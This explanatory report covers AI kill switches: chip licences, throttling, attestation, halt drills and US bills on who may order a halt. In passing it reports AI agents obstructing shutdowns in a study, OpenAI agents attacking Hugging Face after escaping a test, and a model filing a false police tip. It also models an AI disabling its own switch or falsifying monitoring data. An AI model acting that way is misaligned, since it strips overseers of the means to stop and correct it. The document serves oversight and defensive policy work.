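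In the version Petrie and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can apply rules to it. It could require a licence only for training runs above a certain size, or require signatures from several governments before a run could start. It could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if the owner did not install them.

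FlexHEG could also help with copies that a developer cannot recall. The guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could read them. A developer could then install the model on a customer's machines, and the customer could not move it elsewhere. In the case Colgan and colleagues imagined, where a firm ran a licensed model on leased machines, the developer would have kept a way to stop it. The protection would fail if an unencrypted copy of the weights left the approved devices.

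Petrie and colleagues also propose limiting the power of whoever issues the licences. A chip whose licence had expired could keep a set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. These might include running in a small cluster or running specific models that the authorities had approved as safe. Approved services could then continue if licensing failed. The approval would be hard to withdraw, though, and people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. If an approved model turned out to be dangerous, the chips would keep running it.

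Chips cannot enforce some rules. The guarantee processor could tell that a model was looking for flaws in a computer system, but not whether the user meant to repair or exploit them. A developer could also split a large system into several smaller models, each within the permitted size, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to limit what the system could do. Ansari says that putting all enforcement in one processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. Petrie's security blocks avoid that single point of failure but have no tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari favours a FlexHEG design for international agreements, and adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic rules where the companies cooperate.

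### Slowing a chip down

A chip could also slow a suspicious model without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that restrict the flow of data inside the chip. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown is too drastic when nobody is sure whether the model is dangerous, and that a slowdown would give people time to investigate. The owner could maintain the original speed by switching to a smaller model, but that model would be weaker and so should be less dangerous.

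A language model answers a request in two stages. It reads the whole prompt at once, which mainly requires a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which requires constantly fetching data from memory. The proposed circuits affect these stages differently. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the processor cores share, and one acts on a smaller memory inside each core. The table shows how much speed is lost when the chip has an eighth of the normal resource or, for the cache delay, eight times the normal delay.

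| Restriction | Loss of speed when reading a prompt | Loss of speed when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's memory | 63% | 17% |

Ma and Forzani obtained these figures by simulating an A100 in software, and no one has yet confirmed them on a physical chip. They looked only at running models, not training them. When they added up the simulated running times of the main operations in three well-known models, they found a similar overall pattern. The table also implies that a chip would need at least two of the restrictions to slow both kinds of work severely.

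In simulations of six other programs, for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, the restrictions slowed all but one far less than they slowed the language model. The exception was a physics program that also relies heavily on the memory inside each core. Disabling some of the cores slowed nearly every program. Because throttling is more selective, it would be more acceptable in a data centre where many customers share the machines, although any other language model on the same chip would slow down too.

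Each circuit would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible number for such a chip, and could change its setting in a single clock cycle. The model's speed takes longer to change. It took longest to settle when the cache was reduced, about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed part stays usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock rate, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

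An 80% loss of speed still leaves 100,000 chips with the capacity of 20,000, so throttling delays the work but does not replace a halt. Ma and Forzani suggest triggering the slowdown with either a detector on the chip, which would need advances in understanding how models work, or a signed message from a trusted authority. The owner could block the message, just as he could block a stop command, so the circuits are best suited to an owner who wants to restrain his own model. Against an uncooperative owner, they would work better if an expired licence triggered the slowdown, since blocking messages would then only bring it on sooner.

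### How long a refusal takes to work

If a regulator refuses to renew a chip's expiring licence, the chip can keep running until it uses up its current allowance. A chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to use up a licence for 10^21 operations. If the regulator refuses to renew the licences of 100,000 such chips when they are on average half-way through their allowance, they have an average of 5×10^20 operations left each, or 5×10^25 in total.

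That is half of SB 1047's threshold, so a developer halfway through a training run at the threshold could in principle finish it. The same amount of computation would let a trillion-weight model already in use process 25 trillion tokens. If the licences expire at evenly spread times, half the chips will have stopped after two weeks and the last will stop after 29 days. A large training run would be disrupted first, because its chips depend on one another's results and the owner would have to keep reorganising the work as chips stopped. An agent that needed only a few chips could continue on those with the most allowance left.

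The calculation also assumes that the chips run constantly. An allowance of operations limits how much work a chip can do but doesn't set a date by which it must stop, so a chip that was busy half the time would last 58 days. A licence that counts clock cycles, as in Petrie's firmware design, comes closer to setting a deadline. A regulator worried about a training run might care more about the total work, while one worried about a rogue agent would care about the time.

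Shorter licences halt the chips sooner but leave less time to fix accidental failures. If the authority's servers fail, no renewals arrive, and the chips stop just as they would after a refusal. The table assumes the same 100,000 chips, working at full speed, with their expiry times evenly spread and no reserve of licences.

| Licence lasts | Operations allowed per chip | Operations left after refusal, on average half-way through | Chips stopped by the end of a one-day outage |
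|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 10^21 | 5×10^25 | About 3.5% |
| 7 days | 2.4×10^20 | 1.2×10^25 | About 14% |
| 1 day | 3.5×10^19 | 1.7×10^24 | All |
| 1 hour | 1.4×10^18 | 7.2×10^22 | All, within the first hour |

Losing even 3.5% of the chips could interrupt a training run that uses all of them. An operator could avoid this by renewing licences early. If every chip always had at least a week of permission in reserve, an outage of up to a week would stop none of them, but a refusal to renew would also take at least a week to stop any. A licence system therefore cannot guarantee a halt in less time than the longest outage it is meant to tolerate.

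Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. More reliable servers would have fewer outages, making shorter licences practical. Slowing the chips before stopping them would also reduce the harm of an accident, but a deliberate halt would take longer.

At these speeds, a licence would have done little against the three-day attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's chips had carried 29-day licences and a regulator had refused renewals from the start of the attack, only about a tenth of the chips would have stopped by the end. Licences are better suited to dangers that build up over weeks, such as a forbidden training run or a stock of stolen chips. In a sudden emergency, someone with access to the machines could stop them much faster, as could a command that the owner is willing to let through.

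### Design time and older chips

A chipmaker that decided today to include a halt would need years to design, test and manufacture it. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could harden the security features in 18 months to four years. Ansari, drawing on the same research, adds another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If work began in late 2026, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Two papers give similar dates, but this adds little confidence because both rely on the same estimate.

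Chipmakers also might not want to do the work. CNAS proposed that the US government reward them by promising not to restrict exports of chips with specified security features. Chipmakers could put early versions of the licence in firmware and strengthen the hardware in later generations of chips. The licences could keep the same format throughout, so a regulator could start issuing them before the more secure chips existed.

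For chips already in use that can support a firmware licence, Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it, or that owners who decline lose their warranty or favourable treatment when they apply to buy more chips. An owner who plans to defy the regulator has a strong reason to refuse the update, and threats about future purchases may not deter him if he already has enough chips.

Supporters can reply that older chips quickly become a small part of total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the computing power of all Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a halt mechanism, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and less than 4% after four years. This is a good answer for frontier training, which needs more and more of the latest chips. It does not help much with a model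 that is already trained, because the old chips could still run it just as well.

### Tampering

An owner has physical possession of the chip and can try to disable the mechanism. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that firmware licensing is worth having even if it is not perfectly secure, as long as it reduces the number of smuggled chips that work. It would supplement export controls without replacing them.

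Petrie accepts in reply that a physical attack might defeat the firmware design, but he expects it to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The embedded version is meant to prevent a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He considers a government that openly attacks chips it holds a harder case, because it might have influenced the chips' design or know of weaknesses in the cryptography.

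The strength of that reply depends on what the regulator wants to stop. Someone who could unlock one chip a week would take nearly 200 years to unlock 10,000, which is far too long to assemble a modern training cluster, but only a few months to unlock enough to run one copy of a stolen model. A mechanism that makes tampering slow and costly could therefore work well against illegal training but poorly against a single hidden copy.

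How much protection a chip needs also depends on whether anyone inspects it. CNAS proposes making chips tamper-evident first, so that an attack leaves permanent traces, and working towards chips that resist tampering. Visible traces are enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. Ansari argues that tamper evidence should also be the standard for international agreements, as it is for nuclear inspections. FlexHEG would go beyond leaving traces by erasing the chip's secret keys if someone breached the enclosure, and it could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep that response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They admit that this level of physical security could take several years to achieve and that early versions may be less secure.

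### What exists in silicon

Current chips have many of the parts a halt mechanism would need, but not the whole mechanism. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has cryptographic keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot, attestation, and counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. The counters could be the basis of a usage meter, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they can be accessed through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Chips can already change their clock speed to save power, and Ma and Forzani note that a throttle could use similar equipment. Such a throttle would slow every program, not only language models.

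The security blocks, the guarantee processor and the new throttling circuits are still only designs. Ansari found no working prototype of a hardware off-switch in his April 2026 literature review. Axios reported in September 2026 that companies were instead trying a series of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they use.

At least one developer has asked for further hardware controls. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told a conference in Santa Clara in September 2025 that software safety measures assume people can switch off the hardware. He did not say this assumption was wrong, but he called the models "really devious" and wanted to be certain. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* quotes him as saying, "It has to be built into the hardware." *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen,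 2025) lists the features OpenAI had in mind: kill switches that act immediately, constant monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and protected areas within chips for critical processes.

Ho was describing a switch that the company running a model could use to stop it. The switch would not need an expiring licence, and it would give a regulator no power over a company that refused to use it. Either kind of mechanism could satisfy a release condition that required only a "hardware kill switch", so a law would have to specify whether the mechanism must work without the developer's cooperation.

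OpenAI may be able to build its own version without waiting for Nvidia. In August 2026 Ho presented early results from Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running models. OpenAI (2026) describes faster responses from ChatGPT and its models' help in designing the chip. The summary of his talk does not mention a kill switch, so Jalapeño may or may not have one.

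## How outsiders could check that a halt works

Newsom's September order raised the idea of a kill switch that an outside body would check continuously. The state report that followed in November recommends requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Appointing the outside checkers will take longer, because the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving independent verification organizations.

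A developer that says its halt works is making several claims. For a halt built into chips, the design must be sound and the factory must have followed it. The right people, and nobody else, must hold the keys that issue licences. The mechanism must be active on every chip that could run the model, and the model must stop within the stated time. The halt can fail if any of these claims is false, and each needs its own kind of check. A developer that relies on ordinary data-centre controls has no special chips or licence keys for outsiders to inspect, but it must still show that it can find and stop every copy of the model in time.

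### Reviewing the design

One way to check a design is to publish it and let outside engineers look for mistakes. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the whole FlexHEG mechanism open source for this reason. Reviewers could then confirm that the mechanism works and that nobody can use it to spy on the chip's owner. Owners could also compile each firmware update from the published code instead of installing a program they had never seen.

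Petrie wants auditors to check the embedded off-switch by examining the chip's physical layout and confirming that several security blocks guard every path data can take.

A review can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. Petrie admits that random number generators are difficult to verify. A generator with a hidden pattern can produce numbers that look random. An owner who knew the pattern could predict the chip's future nonces and collect licences for them in advance. Partly for this reason, Petrie has some blocks use a counter.

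Petrie and colleagues were unsure in 2024 how much of a FlexHEG chip outsiders could verify. They described an effort to build a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000. Reviewers could examine the unit, but its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

### Inspecting finished chips

Even if a design is sound, the factory could make chips that differ from it. To detect this, Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits, so that inspectors can compare them with the approved design. His off-switch has the authority's public key built into the wiring, so the images should also show whether a chip checks its licences against the right key.

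The size of the sample depends on what the inspectors fear. If someone altered the design before manufacture, every chip in the batch has the same change and a handful of chips could reveal it. Finding a few altered chips in a large batch is much harder:

| Altered chips in a batch of 100,000 | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |

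The second row matters because a hundred altered chips could be enough to run a copy of a model. Inspectors would have to destroy 3% of the batch to have a good chance of catching one of them, and they would also have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors.

Imaging destroys the chip it examines, and it cannot reveal what happens to the other chips after they leave the factory. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest random inspections along the supply chain.

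### Checking who holds the keys

Anyone with the authority's private key can issue licences and keep a chip running, so inspectors need to know who has it. They could begin by examining a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates a key and uses it without revealing it, and watching it create the authority's key. They would record the matching public key and later compare it with the one in the sampled chips. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, has held similar filmed ceremonies with outside witnesses since 2010 to manage the system's master key.

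Petrie recommends storing the licence keys in these modules. He also wants encrypted backups in different places, because destroying every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. However, each backup is another copy that a thief could target.

Witnesses can confirm how many copies of the key existed when the ceremony ended, but they can't rule out copies made later. Inspectors could ask each keyholder to sign a fresh random number, which would prove that the holder still has the key, but a thief could have a copy too. A better way to detect theft would be to compare the number of licences the authority has issued with the number the chips have used. If the chips have used more, someone else is probably issuing licences.

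### Attestation, step by step

To check that the mechanism is active on a particular chip, an inspector can ask it for an attestation, a signed report on itself. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), many video games use a similar security device to prevent cheating. On an AI chip it could work as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip its own private key and signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
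2. Each time the chip starts, protected code computes a hash of every piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. The chip stores the hashes where later programs cannot overwrite them.
3. The inspector sends the chip a nonce.
4. The chip writes a report containing the nonce, the hashes and other facts, such as whether the licence check is switched on, and signs it with its private key.
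5. The inspector verifies the certificate and the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one just sent, and compares the hashes with those of the approved firmware.

The nonce prevents the owner from answering with an old report, but anyone who extracts the private key from the chip can forge new reports. A licence check does not have this weakness, because the chip needs only a public key to perform it. A chip could therefore have an off-switch that is very hard to defeat and still give unreliable evidence that the switch is enabled.

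A genuine report shows which firmware the chip loaded, but not whether an attacker later exploited a flaw in it. It identifies the model only if the software also computes a hash of the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes more ambitious reports, which would cover how much computing power a developer used, what data it trained on and when it deployed a model. These would help an inspector find the relevant chips, but only a test can show that a halt stops them.

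### Counting the chips

Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so attestation requires an inventory. Compiling one is fairly practical because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and very few companies design or manufacture them. Those companies' sales records could provide the first list of serial numbers, owners and locations. Inspectors could then request attestation reports from randomly chosen chips and investigate any that did not return one.

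Sales records soon go out of date, and an inspector's visit can mislead. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. An inspector who counted the chips at that point would have found all of them, but the smuggler then shipped them to China.

CNAS suggests checking chips' locations remotely between visits. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless they extract the chip's private key and put a copy near the server.

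Billing records and electricity meters can reveal activity that is missing from the inventory. Cloud providers already record which customers use which chips and for how long, but Ansari notes that these records omit machines that companies own themselves and don't combine a customer's use of several providers. Electricity readings are less precise. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, which could easily go unnoticed on a meter for the whole building. Ansari also found no published estimate of how often other heavy computing would be mistaken for AI training based on power readings.

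An inventory of chips also has to record what is running on them. A regulator would need an up-to-date list of every version of a model, the machines that run it and any customers who hold copies.

### Inspection and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these checks, which could expose chip layouts to competitors, leak valuable model weights, or reveal customers' confidential data.

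Of the two main chip designs, FlexHEG should be easier to inspect without revealing the rest of the chip, but an embedded off-switch may be harder to remove. With the embedded off-switch, auditors would have to see most of the chip's layout to be sure that no path avoids the blocks. With FlexHEG, the chipmaker could publish the guarantee processor's design and keep most of the AI chip's circuits secret, but inspectors would still have to confirm that no data bypasses that processor.

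Attestation can keep the weights confidential because a hash identifies a file without disclosing it. An inspector could confirm that a machine was running the model version that outside testers had examined, without receiving a copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also suggests that auditors could use hardware protections to evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. It leaves open how to prevent such a system from leaking trade secrets.

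Owners may also fear that a halt mechanism will be used to spy on them. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency presented as a security device but which had a back door that let officials read private data. Petrie and colleagues would require the owner to review and approve every message before it leaves a FlexHEG chip. They think the chips could work in a building with no outside connection. That would reassure the owner, but an inspector would have to visit or rely on the owner to carry messages in and out.

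Some findings will be too sensitive to publish. OpenAI, for example, had the right to edit such material out of METR's account of the Hugging Face attack. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, California's report would have verifiers give regulators their unredacted findings. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, but the developer could no longer decide what the regulator sees.

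### What a halt drill would measure

Someone has to use a halt to find out whether it works, because inspections can only show that it should. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then confirms that it has lost access to all systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that agents should get no access to an organisation's systems until they have passed, and that testers must also run the drill on groups of agents working together. The Hugging Face attack supports testing groups, since OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone.

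A drill for a frontier model would have to cover the developer's staff and machines as well as the agents. The outside tester could choose the time without warning the people on call, and would need evidence other than the developer's own control panel. The main results could be recorded like this:

| Measure | How a tester could obtain it |
|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the order until half the copies, 99% of them and the last one have stopped |
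| Share of machines stopped | Compare the machines running the model before and after, using attestation and power readings for individual racks |
| Copies missed | Hide some harmless marked copies beforehand, for instance on a test server, and count those that the staff fail to find |
| Other services harmed | Count the unrelated jobs and customers interrupted, and how long each interruption lasted |
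| Safe restart | Confirm that someone with authority approved the restart, that the safeguards are on and that agents do not resume the forbidden task |

A drill that reports only an average stopping time, or ends when 99% of the machines have stopped, can miss the most important result, which is how long the last one takes. In July 2026, a drill with that 99% cutoff could have recorded a quick success even though OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running version. The incident also shows why restarts need testing, because the attack on Hugging Face came after OpenAI had taken the affected system offline and then resumed its tests.

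Drills can also do harm. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that businesses could see their work disrupted overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security pointed out that small companies are likely to depend on the same few models, which makes them more exposed. A developer could reduce the damage by moving customers to another model first, but a drill with days of preparation would be a poor test of an emergency halt.

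Licences allow a smaller test. A regulator could secretly choose 1,000 chips from a group of 100,000, refuse to renew their licences and see whether they stop on time. If they all did, the regulator could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the group would fail to stop. That is a very good result for preventing a large training run, but about 300 chips could still keep running, which might be enough to run a dangerous model. The test would also take as long as the licences last, and an owner could start tampering with the chips the day after it ended.

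*The Law of Stop*, a paper by Oren Perez, examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable means of stopping the system in about 80% of them, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those cases, the missing means was legal rather than technical. A drill that begins when an engineer presses a button would not find such a problem. Drills should begin with the person who has to give the order, and test whether the engineer will accept it. Colgan and colleagues, by contrast, criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

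No developer appears to have published the results of a halt drill on a frontier system. The best public evidence on how long a halt takes is OpenAI's own account of the July emergency.

### Why one test before release is not enough

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which automatically stop a process when conditions become hazardous. Such a system may sit unused for years, so a stuck valve or failed sensor may go unnoticed until the next test or emergency. Engineers therefore test the systems repeatedly and calculate how likely they are to fail between tests.

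Suppose that a single device develops hidden failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that each test finds any failure and leads to a prompt repair. The chance that the device has failed is close to zero just after a test. After *t* hours it is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. If the tests are *T* hours apart, the chance rises steadily from zero to λ*T* and then drops back. An emergency could come at any point in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is half the maximum:

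average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

IEC 61508, the international standard for these safety systems, has a more detailed formula that reduces to this one for a single device when repairs are quick. At a rate of 10^-5 failures an hour, or one in about eleven years, the results are:

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.4% |
| 3 months | 1.1% |
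| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 week | 0.08% |

If the developer tested the switch only once, before release, the chance that it had failed would be about 8% after one year, 23% after three years and 35% after five. A regulator that accepted a successful test as permanent proof would be most likely to be wrong about the models that had been in use longest.

Halting a model that runs at several sites requires every switch to work. If ten sites have independent switches, each with a 1.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%. With yearly tests, that chance is about 36%.

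Tests also miss some failures. Suppose a quarterly drill can detect 90% of the possible hidden failures, and the other 10% remain undetected for the five years the equipment is in use. The average probability of failure on demand is then about 3.2%. The failures the drill cannot detect contribute 2.2 percentage points of that, and testing more often would reduce only the remaining 1 point. A developer that practised stopping the software every week but never tested its chip licences could have this problem.

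These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a failure rate for an AI kill switch. The rate is also unlikely to be constant. A valve wears out gradually, but a kill switch could break suddenly whenever a developer changes its models, software or data centres, which may happen every few weeks. It would make sense to repeat the drill after each major change as well as at fixed intervals. California's report makes a related recommendation for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

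### When the system acts against the switch

The comparison with a refinery is weakest if the AI system tries to prevent the halt. The formula holds only if the switch fails at random, regardless of when anyone needs it. But an agent that has broken into the developer's network might disable the switch during the emergency it was installed for.

Suppose the system disables the switch in one emergency out of ten, and the switch can still fail at random in the other nine. With yearly tests, the overall chance of failure is about 14%. Testing every three months reduces it only to 11%, and no amount of routine testing can bring it below 10%. To get below 10%, the developer has to make the switch harder for the system to reach.

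Some experimental evidence suggests that models may interfere with a shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Amelie Knecht and three colleagues, tested whether agents running on 17 models would obstruct another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that the agents did so in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of the control runs. This difference supports testing agents in groups. The tests took place in controlled environments, so the percentages don't measure how often agents would obstruct a shutdown in a real data centre.

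A model might also behave well in a drill because it recognises the drill. OpenAI's agents took an interest in their automated scorer, which suggests that agents may pay close attention to how people test them. Unannounced drills would help, although a model might still notice that the order to stop had no obvious reason.

Testers could instead play the part of the hostile system. They would start with the passwords and network access an agent could plausibly obtain, then try to block the halt order, falsify the monitoring data or start a new copy of the model elsewhere. This would test the switch better than waiting for a model to misbehave, and it would be safer because people would control the attack. But it would cover only the methods the testers thought of, and a model more capable than them might find another.

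## Who may order a halt, and the risk of abuse

US lawmakers have not yet settled who should order the use of a halt switch. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that it is dangerously unclear who would use the switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would stop and what would justify using them. Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the decision to a cabinet secretary, while a Senate bill would leave it to the companies.

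### Five possible holders

Whoever can order a halt can misuse that power by leaving a dangerous model running or by stopping a useful one without good reason. Rules that prevent one error often make the other more likely. The table shows how each possible holder of this power could fail.

| Holder | If unwilling | If mistaken | If hacked | If abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keeps a profitable model running | Dismisses a real warning | An intruder, or the model itself, blocks the halt | Cuts off a customer that competes with it |
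| Cloud operator | Protects a large customer | Stops the wrong machines | An intruder shuts down many customers at once | Stops a rival's model |
| Chip maker | Renews every licence to protect its sales | Stops healthy chips in many countries through a software error | A thief uses its signing keys | Demands favours in return for renewals |
| One government | Spares a company it favours | Acts on poor technical advice | An intruder sends a false order | Punishes a company or another country |
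| Several parties together | Fail to agree in time | All rely on the same faulty evidence | An intruder has to breach several of them | A majority acts against the rest |

The developer knows the model best and can usually stop it fastest. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants to leave the switch with the developer. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. Developer control would prevent political abuse, but it depends on a company acting against its commercial interests. It also depends on the company noticing the danger, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and urged the industry to monitor its models continuously and automatically.

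A cloud operator can halt a model when its developer refuses to, if the model runs on the operator's machines. But the largest cloud companies also sell their own AI models, so they would sometimes be judging a competitor. A chip maker with control over licences could stop many more developers, because developers in many countries use its chips. It has no special knowledge of what their models are doing, though, so it would be better suited to carrying out someone else's decision than to making one.

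A government can compel all of these companies to act, and courts and voters can hold it to account. It also has its own interests, since it may use the model it has to judge. One of the House bills, the FRONTIER Act, defines catastrophic risk to exclude risks that arise from the federal government's own lawful activity.

A government can have the authority to order a halt without being able to carry it out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the other House bill would leave developers to carry out the order, without giving officials access to the developers' servers. To cause a halt, an intruder in the government's network would therefore have to deceive the developer's staff with a false order. A government that controlled chip licences could halt a model without anyone else's help, and the developer could challenge the decision only afterwards.

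### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government halted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without using any special hardware. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors one of the House bills. According to his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the models were so capable at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down.

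The order applied to foreign nationals. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. A developer with millions of users can rarely be sure of each one's nationality, so the safest way to obey such an order is to withdraw the model from everyone.

The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and had kept control of the models. The government later reversed the order, which shows that a legal halt can be temporary.

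Users abroad had the least say in the order, which cut off people at institutions in allied countries who could not vote out the government that issued it. A hardware halt could have cut them off too, but the government did not need one. Export law was also poorly suited because Congress did not write it to settle when an AI model is too dangerous to run or how long officials may stop it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

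Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a much longer bill on the oversight of frontier developers. Section 8 of that bill covers emergency orders.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
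|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk, with or without an incident |
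| Models | Systems whose development took over $100 million of computing, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them | Models whose training took more than 10^26 operations |
| Training | Not mentioned | Included |
| Internal use | Unclear | Included |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Appeal | Reconsideration by the department, and review by a federal appeals court | A hearing at the department, then review by a federal district court once there is a final order |
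| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with up to 10 years in prison for a wilful violation |
| Check that the developer obeyed | Audit, operational data, site inspection or other forensic review | None specified |
| Duty to be able to halt | Yes | No |
| Duty to install hardware | No | No |

The first bill requires only a "technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. Software controls, or staff who can switch off the right machines, could meet this requirement. Section 8 of the second bill requires the developer to obey a halt order but not to prepare for one.

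#### When an order would be lawful

The AI Kill Switch Act can cover incidents that cause little harm. It applies to unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, but also to a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. FOX 13 Seattle reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide during internal testing. Similar behaviour outside a test might count as a covered incident. A secretary who wanted to act against a company might therefore soon find a pretext, and the main protection would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

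The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold for harm, requiring a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But the Secretary of Commerce can act on a forecast. This could prevent a disaster that the other bill would address only after it happened, though a company will find it harder to disprove a forecast than a claim about a past event.

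Lieu's bill doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack or the Anthropic case very well, though his office presents it as an answer to both. The draft is dated 13 July, while OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack two days before the bill's introduction on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So the sponsors had this text before the public knew what OpenAI's agents had done. The bill also excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

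Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" is not limited to controlled environments. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating that the exclusion no longer covers a test once it affects outsiders.

In the Anthropic case, Lieu's office objects to what the models could do and cites no incident they had caused. A dangerous ability alone would not justify an order under Lieu's bill, but it might under the FRONTIER Act if the Secretary of Commerce judged that disaster was imminent. The order could also apply only to foreign nationals, since section 8 allows restrictions on particular categories of people.

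Section 8 would also prevent officials, including the President, from using any other law to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to section 8. If both bills passed unchanged, this could block some orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a rival state.

#### Which activities and copies an order would reach

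The two bills also differ on models that a developer keeps to itself. Lieu's bill defines a covered system by its computing cost alone, so a company that qualifies because of the models it sells might also have to obey an order about an internal model, although Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. A company that sold nothing would not be covered, however dangerous its models were. Orders under the bill "may include" stopping a model from running or shutting it down. The wording allows other measures, but it would give a secretary little support for stopping a training run.

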